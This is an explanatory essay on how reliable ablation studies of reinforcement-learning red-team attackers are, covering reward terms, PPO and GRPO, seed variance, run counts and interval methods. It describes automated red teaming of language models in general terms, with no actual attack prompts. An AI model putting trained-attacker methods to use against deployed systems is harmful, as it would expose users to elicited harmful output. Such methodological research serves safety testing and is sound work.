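# How far to trust ablation studies of red-team attackers trained by reinforcement learning

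## Trained attackers, ablations and where random variation comes in

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. With language models, it mostly means writing prompts that draw out what the model should withhold, such as insults, private data or instructions for a crime. People have done this by hand for years, and researchers now also train language models to do it using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. These training methods now combine several reward terms, penalties and stages. To show that one of these parts matters, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they train again without that part and see what changes.

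The result also changes when nothing is removed. Running the same code with a different random seed produces a different attacker, and another team's implementation of the same method may differ even more. How much an ablation can establish depends on how large its effect is compared with this variation.

### The training loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the training loop for language models, and later work has largely kept its structure. The attacker, the model being trained, writes a prompt, and the target, the model under attack, answers it. A judge, either a classifier or another language model, scores the answer for harmfulness. That score is the attacker's reward, and an update to the attacker's weights makes high-scoring prompts more likely. The loop needs only the target's answers, not access to its internals.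 In most studies the target stays fixed. When researchers train it too, they call it the defender.

Perez and colleagues used a 280-billion-parameter chatbot as the target and a smaller model, trained to recognise offensive replies, as the judge. Before any attack training, 3.7% of half a million generated questions drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but at that setting 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the attacker had found one kind of question that worked and kept repeating it. Many of the components that later methods add, and that later ablations remove, are meant to prevent this loss of variety.

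Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, added several components, meaning parts of the training method that one can remove while the rest still runs. They gave the attacker a stated goal for each prompt and had a language model judge whether the reply met that specific goal. When the goal was to elicit unsafe content, they averaged this judgment with the score of a general moderation model. They also let the attacker make several attempts in a row and rewarded it for making each one different from the last.

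The usual outcome measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Many papers instead compute it as the share of behaviours (individual harmful requests from a benchmark) on which the attacker succeeds. ASR@k allows the attacker k tries at each behaviour.

### An objective with removable terms

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, wrote their method as a single sum, which makes it easy to see what an ablation could delete. The attacker π reads an instruction z and writes a prompt x, to which the target replies with y. Training maximises the average of

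R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ₀ · log π(x | z) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)

R(y) is the attack reward, here a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic. The KL penalty measures how far the attacker's choice of words has drifted from that of π₀, the pretrained model it started from, and keeps the prompts close to ordinary language. The third term is an entropy bonus. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the minus sign turns it into a large reward for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write.

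B₁ and B₂ are novelty rewards, a form of what other papers call diversity rewards. B₁ falls as a prompt shares more word sequences with the attacker's earlier prompts. B₂ falls as the prompt gets closer in meaning to those earlier prompts, measured by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two sentences mean similar things. A prompt therefore earns less each time the attacker repeats it. Setting the entropy and novelty weights to zero leaves the plain reinforcement learning of Perez and colleagues, which Hong and colleagues used as their baseline.

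In this sum, the KL penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting model, while the entropy bonus pushes it towards randomness and so away from that model. Removing either term therefore changes the effect of the other. The result of an ablation also depends on the weight chosen for the term being removed. Hong and colleagues set both novelty weights to 1.0 and the entropy weight to 0.01, and they found that an entropy weight of 1.0 considerably reduced the share of successful attacks. An ablation of the entropy bonus compares a weight of zero with one chosen weight, and a badly chosen weight can make a useful term look harmful.

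### PPO and GRPO

The objective defines what to maximise but not how to change the weights, and two algorithms dominate for that step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which Hong and colleagues used. PPO first estimates an advantage A for each choice the model made, roughly the reward it led to minus the expected reward. The expected reward comes from a value function, a separate predictor that trains alongside the model. PPO then takes the ratio r between the probability of that choice under the new weights and under the old ones, and maximises the smaller of r · A and the same product with r clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, once a good choice has become 20% more likely, PPO gains nothing by raising its probability further in that round. This lets PPO make several passes over one batch of data without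 ruining the model. The drawback is that the value function for a language model is typically another network about as large as the model itself, and it has to predict token by token a reward that usually arrives only at the end.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the value function. For each instruction the model writes a whole group of outputs, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of output i is

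Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the output receives it. Suppose an attacker writes four prompts for one behaviour and only one succeeds, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Since everything rests on comparison within the group, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

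If all four fail, the formula divides zero by zero. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), who trained attackers and defenders with GRPO, set the advantage to zero in that case, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. Early training against a well-defended target may consist mostly of such groups, and the timing of the first success is then partly luck. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the problem with a second reward that scores the attacker's own prompt, so the attacker can learn even while every attack fails.

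The choice of algorithm also changes what some ablations mean. The usual PPO set-up for language models subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty affects the weight updates through the value function and the advantage. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss, so two papers that both report removing "the KL penalty" may have made rather different changes.

### Ablations, arms and designs

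A small ablation by Schulman and colleagues illustrates the basic terms. They trained simulated robots on seven tasks with different versions of the PPO objective. Each version is an arm, or one configuration in the comparison. A run is one complete training, and its seed is the number that starts its random choices. Each arm had three seeds per task, for a total of 21 runs. Scores were scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the arm with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

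The gap between an average score of −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with the best clipping setting is large enough to believe without a statistical test, although the negative sign comes from a single task on which the unclipped version did far worse than random. The gaps between clipping settings are much smaller. Clipping at 0.1 averaged 0.76 and clipping at 0.3 averaged 0.70. Schulman and colleagues report no measure of spread for these averages, so it is hard to say whether the order would hold with new seeds. Differences in ablations of trained attackers are often closer in size to the gap between 0.76 and 0.82 than to the gap between the clipped and unclipped versions.

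Most ablations use a one-at-a-time design, in which each ablated arm is the full method with one component removed. With k components, this takes k + 1 arms, including the full method. A full factorial design trains every combination of present and absent components, which takes 2ᵏ arms, or 8 for three components and 128 for seven. Fractional designs save runs by training a chosen subset of these combinations, but *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review from tissue engineering, states that the interactions must be negligible compared with the main effects.

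An interaction is the amount by which one component's effect depends on another. Write M₁₁ for the average outcome with components A and B both present, M₁₀ with only A, M₀₁ with only B and M₀₀ with neither. The interaction is

M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀

which equals the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. Swap A and B and the number stays the same. Here is an invented case, with ASR as the outcome:

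| | Without curriculum | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Without novelty reward | 10% | 30% |
| With novelty reward | 20% | 60% |

The interaction is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 20 percentage points. Removing the novelty reward from the full method loses 30 points, while adding it to the bare method gains 10. Its main effect, the average over both settings of the curriculum, is 20. All three numbers are correct measures of the novelty reward's effect, but a one-at-a-time ablation of the full method would give only the 30. It would also give a loss of 40 points for removing the curriculum, and the two losses add up to 70 points, although the whole method gained only 50 over the bare method.

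Whether two components interact also depends on the scale. The novelty reward doubles the success rate with or without the curriculum, so there is no interaction when effects are measured as ratios. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same formula for medical treatments, along with versions for risk ratios and odds ratios, each with its own definition of "no interaction". A paper that calls its components independent should state the scale. Hong and colleagues write that their reward terms combine "additively" to raise diversity, which amounts to claiming that the interactions on their diversity scores are close to zero.

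### Where the variation comes from

A measured success rate can change with the training seed, the test behaviours, the sampled completions, the judge, the target or the implementation, even when the method as described stays the same.

The seed sets the order of the instructions and the random choices in the attacker's responses. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied this kind of randomness in supervised learning, where a model trains on a fixed set of labelled examples. On five tasks, they varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data changed the results most. The random starting weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. These contributions were not independent, so one cannot simply add them up. Their combined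 effect was about as large as the typical published improvement over the previous best method.

These figures may understate the problem for attackers. Unlike a supervised model, whose training data is fixed, an attacker generates its own, so an early success on one kind of prompt influences everything it tries afterwards.

Testing also adds randomness. A benchmark's behaviours are a sample of the harmful requests people might make, and a different sample would give a different success rate for the same attacker. The target usually samples its answers too, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this matters when a study allows repeated tries. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. They also sent 160 unmodified requests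 to a Llama 2 chat model at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random, and counted a request as successful if any of its 50 answers was. The success rate was 83% without any attack method. An ablation can therefore give different results for success on one try (ASR@1) and success within 50 tries (ASR@50).

More runs and more test items average out random variation from seeds, behaviours and completions, but they don't correct a judge that errs in a consistent direction. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two targets, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge leans towards false alarms on one target and misses on the other, the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%. An ablation runs the same risk whenever a component changes how the attacks read. For example, an attacker trained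 without its KL penalty may write stranger prompts, which may draw garbled replies that some judges count as successes.

Targets can differ in version, system prompt and decoding settings, and a component that helps against one target may do nothing against another. Implementation includes details the equations leave out, such as the software library, how the code scales rewards and any unreported settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GRPO successfully, but they mention that the developers of AdvGame, another method that trains attacker and defender together, found it unstable for much the same purpose and switched to a different algorithm.

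### Three questions an ablation might answer

How much this variation matters depends on the question being asked. One verified success is enough to show that a trained attacker can find failures in a target, even if nine other seeds found nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

However, a classifier's score alone does not verify a failure. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model with extensive safety training. The four replies they print in the main text, which the classifier rated between 51% and 94% likely to be toxic, are muddled and polite. One says that college football is not a real activity. Judging by these four, the classifier flagged odd text at least as often as toxic text, so someone would have to read the 196 replies before counting them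 as failures. A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because it covers only the prompts the attacker tried.

Whether a component helps on average in future training runs depends on the difference between two distributions of outcomes, and a single run per arm gives only one draw from each. Estimating that difference requires repeated training in both arms and a statement of what stayed fixed, because an average over seeds against one target with one judge applies only to that target and judge. A practitioner may need a different quantity from the average. Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating the probability that one method beats the other in a single run, which suits someone who can train only once. A team that trains ten attackers and keeps the best would care about the upper end of the distribution.

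A reliable difference between arms doesn't explain why a component helps. Hong and colleagues added novelty rewards to make attacks more varied, and were surprised that the rewards also raised the success rate against instruction-following targets. They suggest that better exploration led the attacker to prompts it would otherwise have missed. That may well be right, but a novelty reward also changes the size of the total reward and keeps it shifting during training as old prompts lose their value. Either effect might stop an attacker from settling too early, whatever its prompts are about. Removing the novelty reward removes all of these effects at once. To separate them, one could train an arm that receives the same bonuses at random, regardless of novelty, and compare how widely the attackers in each arm searched.

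## How many runs an ablation needs, and what its interval covers

Suppose a team trains an attacker several times with its diversity reward and several times without it, then compares the average success rates. Each average will be somewhat off because it comes from a limited number of random seeds. Whether the team can detect a real difference despite that error depends on the size of the effect, the number of runs and the seed standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single run typically falls from the average of many runs that differ only in their seed.

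### From the spread between runs to the number of runs

Write σ for the seed standard deviation, Δ for the true effect of the component and n for the number of runs per arm. The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), because both arms contribute error. A test at the 5% level calls a difference significant once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall short half the time. For the measured difference to pass the threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That gives

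Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ · √(2/n), and so n ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

The 80% is the power of the test, its chance of detecting an effect that exists. With a seed standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting an effect of 5 points takes about 16 runs per arm, 3 points about 44, and 2 points about 99. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats σ as known. An exact calculation for the t-test accounts for estimating σ from the same runs, which adds about one run to each figure.

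Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gets the same three counts for language models trained on tasks such as mathematics and search, using a run-to-run standard deviation of "about 0.05". Verma does not say in the chapter with the calculation which runs produced that figure, but insists that the formula should include only the spread between independent training runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set.

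The 5 points may not meet this standard. The book has a table of repeated measurements, with up to four seeds on 30 competition problems, and two of its rows are base models with no reinforcement learning. Their standard deviations are 3.2 and 4.1 points. These models have no training seed to vary, so the spread must come from sampling their answers again. The standard deviations for the trained models in the same table, which run from 2.7 to 11.7 points, probably have the same origin. Verma also gives an example in which lower variance cuts the requirement from 56 runs to about 7, and those counts fit two of the standard deviations in this table. Five points is therefore a convenient round number for worked examples, not a measurement of how much trained attackers vary.

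It is a plausible size, though. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) retrained one supervised configuration with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both were more runs than they could do. These counts are for 90% power, which raises the 15.7 in the formula to 21.

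Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation itself. If results follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 4.4 points estimated from three runs has a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 28 points. Small pilot studies also underestimate the standard deviation on average. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a statistics tutorial for reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) work through a case in which a five-run pilot underestimates it by 40%, which leads the researcher to plan 7 runs per arm when the comparison needs 17. About one in six five-run pilots will underestimate it by at least that much. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot, followed by more runs than the formula prescribes, but the pilot alone would use up the budget of most people who train language models.

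Too few runs also inflate the effects that a study does find. With three runs per arm, a seed standard deviation of 5 points and a component that truly adds 5 points, a study has about 16% power, so it fails to detect the effect roughly five times out of six. In the remaining cases, the measured difference averages nearly 10 points, because only large differences reach significance. If researchers published only the significant results from ablations like this one, they would report effects about twice their real size.

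### When the claim is that a component makes no difference

Ablation tables also support the opposite kind of claim, that a component is unnecessary because removing it changed little. Colas and colleagues warn that a test which finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none. The width of the interval indicates how large an effect the runs could have missed. For two arms of n runs each, the half-width is t · σ · √(2/n), where the multiplier t is 2.78 for three runs per arm and falls towards 1.96 as runs accumulate. With a standard deviation of 5 points, this gives:

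| Runs per arm | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±11.3 points | ±8.7 points |
| 5 | ±7.3 points | ±5.9 points |
| 10 | ±4.7 points | ±3.9 points |
| 20 | ±3.2 points | ±2.7 points |
| 44 | ±2.1 points | ±1.8 points |

If three runs with the component and three without it have the same average success rate, the component may still raise or lower the success rate by 11 points.

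An equivalence test is the proper way to support a claim of no effect. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they would regard as too small to matter. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no effect, whereas an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the margin, in one direction or the other. The researchers may claim equivalence only if the data rule out effects that large in both directions. In practice, they check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies between minus and plus the margin, using 90% because each direction gets its own one-sided test at 5%.

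At three runs per arm, the 90% interval is ±8.7 points, so even identical averages cannot establish equivalence within 5 points. If a component has no effect, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 17.1 · (σ/margin)² runs per arm. That is 18 runs for a margin of 5 points and 48 for a margin of 3, slightly more than it takes to detect an effect of the same size. The choice of margin also needs to be justified, because three points may be negligible for an attacker that succeeds 60% of the time but are most of the result for one that succeeds 4% of the time.

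### Why resampling behaviours is not enough

A paper can report a fairly narrow interval with only one run per arm by using a behaviour bootstrap. The researchers take the recorded outcomes on, say, 400 test behaviours, draw 400 of them at random with replacement and recompute the success rate. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the success rates. Because the trained attacker stays the same throughout, the interval covers how much its success rate might change on a different sample of behaviours. It doesn't cover how much the rate might change if the team trained the attacker again.

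Suppose each arm has one run, both attackers succeed on about half of 400 behaviours, and the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points. Sampling of behaviours gives each arm a standard error of √(0.5 · 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points, and gives the difference between arms a standard error of 3.5 points. The bootstrap measures only this sampling error. Adding the variance from seeds brings the total to 2.5² + 5² = 31.25 for each arm and 62.5 for the difference, so the standard error of the difference is actually 7.9 points. The 95% interval should be about ±15 points, but the published interval is ±7. If the component has no effect, the published interval will still exclude zero 38% of the time instead of 5%.

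A larger test set makes the mismatch between the reported and real standard errors worse. With 4,000 behaviours, the reported standard error falls to 1.1 points but the real one only falls to 7.2, and a component with no effect looks significant 76% of the time. Testing both attackers on the same behaviours and resampling them in pairs is good practice because it cancels out differences in difficulty between behaviours. However, it also shrinks the reported error without reducing the variation between seeds.

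Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a benchmark of 1,000 questions, which gave an interval of ±3.4 points from question sampling. Their three seeds spanned 7.7 points, more than every effect of data or training recipe they had been interpreting. In robot control, *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a range across three seeds that is more than five times the standard deviation from rescoring.

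A behaviour bootstrap still gives the right interval for some claims. A team comparing two finished attackers to see which breaks more of a target's defences doesn't need to know what other seeds would have produced. Verma similarly accepts a single seed for a measurement such as decoding speed, where repeated measurement limits the error, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy from training. An ablation is a claim about the training method, so its interval has to include the variation between training runs.

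### The t-test and the bootstrap over runs

With several runs per arm, the usual choice is between Welch's t-test and a bootstrap that resamples runs. Welch's test divides the difference between the two averages by its estimated standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is an arm's average, s its standard deviation across runs and n its number of runs. Unlike the older two-sample test, Welch's version does not assume that both arms vary equally. This suits ablations, because removing a stabilising term such as the KL penalty may make runs more erratic as well as worse. The test compares t with a threshold that depends on the number of runs and on how evenly the variation is split between the arms. With three runs per arm, the threshold is 2.78 if both arms vary equally, and it approaches 4.30 if nearly all the variation is in one of them.

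The bootstrap draws runs with replacement within each arm, recomputes the difference between the averages and repeats this thousands of times. It doesn't assume a particular distribution, but the observed runs must resemble the full range of possible runs, which three runs can hardly do. Three runs allow only ten distinct resamples per arm, on average one resample in nine repeats a single run three times, and no resample can contain a result worse than the worst observed run. The interval is therefore too narrow. For roughly normal results, it is about 58% as wide as the t-test's interval at three runs per arm, 76% at five and 88% at ten.

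Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs on a simulated running robot, treating them as different algorithms although both used the same code. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031 and the bootstrap interval excluded zero, so both tests wrongly indicated a significant difference. To see how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly split random selections of them into two groups and tested the groups against each other. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. They recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

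*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the reverse: the bootstrap by default, and the t-test where the results fit its assumptions. It also notes that the bootstrap generally needs more data, and its own example uses 30 runs. With 30 runs, the two methods give similar intervals for well-behaved results, so the choice between them matters mainly at the three to ten runs that people can realistically do, where Welch's test is safer.

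Neither method can account for a kind of failure that is absent from the runs. Some training methods work well in most runs and collapse in the rest, and the results that Colas and colleagues resampled seemed to fall into two such clusters. If one run in four collapses, a set of three runs will include no collapse 42% of the time. The three results will then be close together, and any interval based on them will be narrow and probably wrong. Reporting every run's result takes one line in a table and lets readers see any collapses that did occur.

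### Ten runs or a hundred

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, advise people who are limited to 3 to 10 runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and checked what smaller samples would have shown. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs per game. They propose instead the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, so a few extreme scores cannot dominate it.

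The interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each game separately and recomputes the interquartile mean each time. The method can work with few runs per game because it pools scores across games, and ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores. It was tested on one algorithm, using 200 runs to estimate the true value. With 10 or more runs, the 95% intervals contained that value about 95% of the time, but with 3 runs they were too narrow.

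Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were much more pessimistic, advising against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm-environment pair. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. From these runs they drew 1,000 artificial experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair, and counted how often the intervals failed. The exact threshold depends on how the environments are weighted. In the text, they report a threshold above 100 for equal weights, but in the caption to the same result they give 10, 50 or 100 for different weightings.

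The two studies applied different tests to different quantities. Jordan and colleagues used the mean, which includes the extreme runs that the interquartile mean discards. Small samples represent those runs worst, but Jordan and colleagues chose to include them because anyone who wants an algorithm to work reliably has to count its bad runs. They also required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time, so they divided the permitted 5% error by 8 × 14 = 112. Each interval then had to run from roughly the 0.02nd to the 99.98th percentile of the resampled averages. With 10,000 resamples, only about two lie beyond each end, and a bootstrap from few runs is least accurate at such extremes. Agarwal and colleagues checked ordinary 95% intervals for one algorithm. Ten runs may well be enough for that test and far too few for the one Jordan and colleagues used.

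Ablations of attackers fit neither study well. The advice for 3 to 10 runs relies on pooling many tasks, but an attacker trained against one target gives only one success rate per run. The 400 test behaviours can't serve as separate tasks, because a single training run produces all 400 outcomes and a lucky seed can raise many of them together, whereas each Atari score came from its own training run. Resampling the behaviours as if they were independent repeats the error of the behaviour bootstrap. With a single target, the stratified bootstrap becomes a plain bootstrap of three to ten numbers, which Agarwal and colleagues call less useful when there are few runs. Pooling can help when a study trains separate attackers against several targets, although four targets are still far fewer than 26 games.

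The interquartile mean also discards the best and worst runs, which matter most to a team that keeps only its best attacker or can do only one run. A Welch interval over runs and a list of the individual results are usually more informative about a component's average effect.

### Shared seeds

Researchers often give both arms the same seeds, hoping the luck will cancel out. If ρ is the correlation between the two arms' results when they share a seed, the variance of the average difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. Sharing seeds therefore halves the number of runs required when ρ is 0.5, but does not reduce it when ρ is zero.

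A paired analysis also leaves less information for estimating the spread, because it uses n differences instead of 2n separate results. With three pairs, the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing narrows the interval on average only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58. The threshold is about 0.31 with five pairs and about 0.14 with ten. The researchers can estimate the correlation from their own runs, but three pairs are far too few to do it well.

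In reinforcement learning, the results of two arms that share a seed are probably only weakly correlated. The arms start out alike, but their weights differ after the first update, and they can diverge early because each attacker generates its own training data. Even two runs of identical code may not match, because parallel computation on graphics processors is not fully deterministic, as Agarwal and colleagues note. They add that a fixed set of seeds may favour one method by chance, and that agreement on those seeds doesn't show how the method would do on new ones.

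The two versions' results can correlate more strongly if the runs share more than the seed. For cases where even a second full run is too expensive, Jordan and colleagues suggest freezing a run partway through, changing one part of the method, training briefly, measuring the result and returning to the frozen state. With an attacker, both versions would have the same history up to the branch, so they would share much of the same luck. But the experiment would show the component's effect only over a short stretch from that point, and a diversity reward may have most of its effect earlier or help only much later.

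### Several ablations at once

When researchers test several components one at a time, each comparison adds another chance of a false finding. If seven components have no effect and researchers test each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

The comparisons in a real ablation are not independent, because every arm is compared with the same full method. With equal numbers of runs in all arms, this lowers the chance of at least one false finding to about 23%, but the false findings tend to occur together. If the full method had lucky seeds, all seven components look useful. With one run per arm, a single good run of the full method is enough to produce a table in which every removal seems to hurt, which looks like strong evidence that the design is right.

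The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which Colas and colleagues recommend in some form. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of seven ablations must be significant at the 0.7% level. This raises the 15.7 in the sample-size formula to about 25. To detect 5-point effects with a seed standard deviation of 5 points, each of the eight arms then needs 25 runs instead of 16, or 200 runs in total.

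Giving the full method more runs than each ablated arm makes the comparisons more precise for the same total number of runs, because the full method's error enters every comparison. With k ablated arms, the best ratio is about √k to one. For example, 40 runs split equally among the full method and seven ablated arms give five runs each. If the full method instead gets 12 runs and each ablated arm gets four, the total is still 40, but every comparison with the full method is as precise as it would be with six runs per arm, which would take 48 runs.

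Corrections for multiple tests don't account for choices made before the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers scored algorithms by their best result during training or across runs, instead of the usual average of final results. When they rescored an older algorithm, DER, the same way a newer one, CURL, had been scored, DER came out far above CURL's published scores. An ablation has the same problem if the team develops the full method over many attempts, keeps the best run and then trains each ablated version once. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, every component would appear to add nearly 6 points on average, even if none had any effect.

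## What happens when only the seed changes

Planning an ablation requires an estimate of the standard deviation across seeds, and the only way to estimate it is to train the same configuration several times with different seeds. Robot control researchers did this years before attackers trained by reinforcement learning became common, and one of their experiments is still a standard warning about using too few runs.

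### Ten identical runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves, which show the score over the course of training, within each group. The two average curves were far apart (t-test, t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), so a reader who saw them labelled as two algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

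The experiment shows how far apart two five-run averages can be, but not how often they differ that much. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them should look significant at the 5% level even if the test works perfectly. The paper gives no rule for choosing the split. The t-statistic and p-value it reports are averages over the whole learning curve, so they don't match a single test on ten final scores, where a t of 9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Colas and colleagues provide better evidence on frequency. They repeatedly split runs at random and found that the false-positive rate of Welch's test was only slightly above 5%.

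The same paper shows how much the spread depends on the task. PPO averaged 3,043 points on the running robot, with a 95% interval from 1,920 to 4,165, or about 37% either side of the mean. On a hopping robot it averaged 2,715, with an interval of only about 5% either side. Researchers therefore can't assume that PPO's seed spread on one task will hold on another.

### Repeated runs of language models

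Three studies from 2026 repeated reinforcement learning on language models, and scores for the same configuration differed by at most 2 points. Language model runs may give more similar results than robot controller runs because they all start from the same pretrained weights, while a robot controller starts from random weights, so its runs differ from the first step.

In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right part of a screenshot, first with supervised training and then with GRPO. They ran the GRPO stage three times from the same supervised checkpoint. To rule out noise from the test, they also scored one finished model three times on different processors, and it got 278 of 510 clicks right each time.

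Xiao, Xu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, three times with their own method and three times with DAPO, a variant of GRPO (*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, 2026). Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to improve machine-learning programs, with and without a reward for useful intermediate steps (*MLToolBench*, 2026). Kirouane and Petrocheilos found much more variation in their Greek-language study, but they used supervised training.

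| Study | Training | Runs | What the seed controlled | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Chen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning from one supervised checkpoint | 3 in one arm | Optimiser, data order, sampled answers | Range of 0.4 to 0.9 points on three tests |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning from one released model | 3 in each of two arms | Data order, sampled answers | Standard deviation of 0.32 and 0.34 points |
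| Yu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning from one supervised checkpoint | 3 in each of two arms | Task order, sampled attempts | Standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning | 3 in one arm | Initial values of added weights, data order | Standard deviation of 4.4 points, range of 7.7 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the gap between the second and last rows is too large for that to explain. Pooling the two arms of Xiao and colleagues' study gives a standard deviation of 0.33 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.9.

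That spread is small enough to confirm their main result, that their method beat DAPO by 3.15 points on average. They paired runs that shared a seed and got a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65 points for the difference. But sharing a seed did not make the results more alike. The correlation between paired results was about −0.7, though three pairs are too few to estimate it reliably. A Welch test, which treats the six results as unpaired, gives a narrower interval of about 2.4 to 3.9 points.

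Their ablation results are less certain. They repeated only the full method and DAPO, so each ablated version has a single result. With a standard deviation estimated from six runs, two single runs have to differ by about 1.3 points for the difference to be significant. The method changes the weight that training gives to whole answers and to individual tokens. Removing the answer weighting lowered the average over all 14 benchmarks by 1.6 points, and removing the token weighting lowered it by 1.25. Leaving out the contrast between correct and incorrect answers when selecting tokens lowered it by 0.7. They conclude that all the components contribute, but only the 1.6-point drop is clearly larger than seed noise. An ablation usually removes one part of a method, so its effect tends to be smaller than the gain from the whole method and needs more runs to confirm.

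Li Chen and colleagues also claim slightly too much. They write that, on every benchmark they report, the range of scores across seeds is smaller than the gap between their best configuration and every version that skipped reinforcement learning or started it late. Their results support this on two benchmarks of real desktop screenshots. But on the test set that resembles the training data, the best configuration scored 76.5%, the same as the corresponding supervised model. On a third benchmark of real screenshots, it scored 0.1 points below a version that started reinforcement learning late.

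### Why the Greek-language study found more

The three Greek-language runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, so most of the spread comes from one bad run. That run scored 35.6% on logic, while the others scored 56.2% and 54.0%. It also left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. If the overall score weights its three subjects equally, logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points between this run and the average of the other two.

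The breakdown suggests several reasons for the difference from the other studies. One is averaging, since a 20-point drop in one subject out of three lowers the overall score by almost 7 points, while the same drop on one of 14 benchmarks lowers the average by only 1.4. The type of training may matter too. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers tends to fix formatting failures, and when Kirouane and Petrocheilos later applied it to one of their models, the share of missing answer lines fell from 24% to 2.5%. Fixing these failures could also narrow the spread between runs, but testing that would require repeating the reinforcement learning on the same model.

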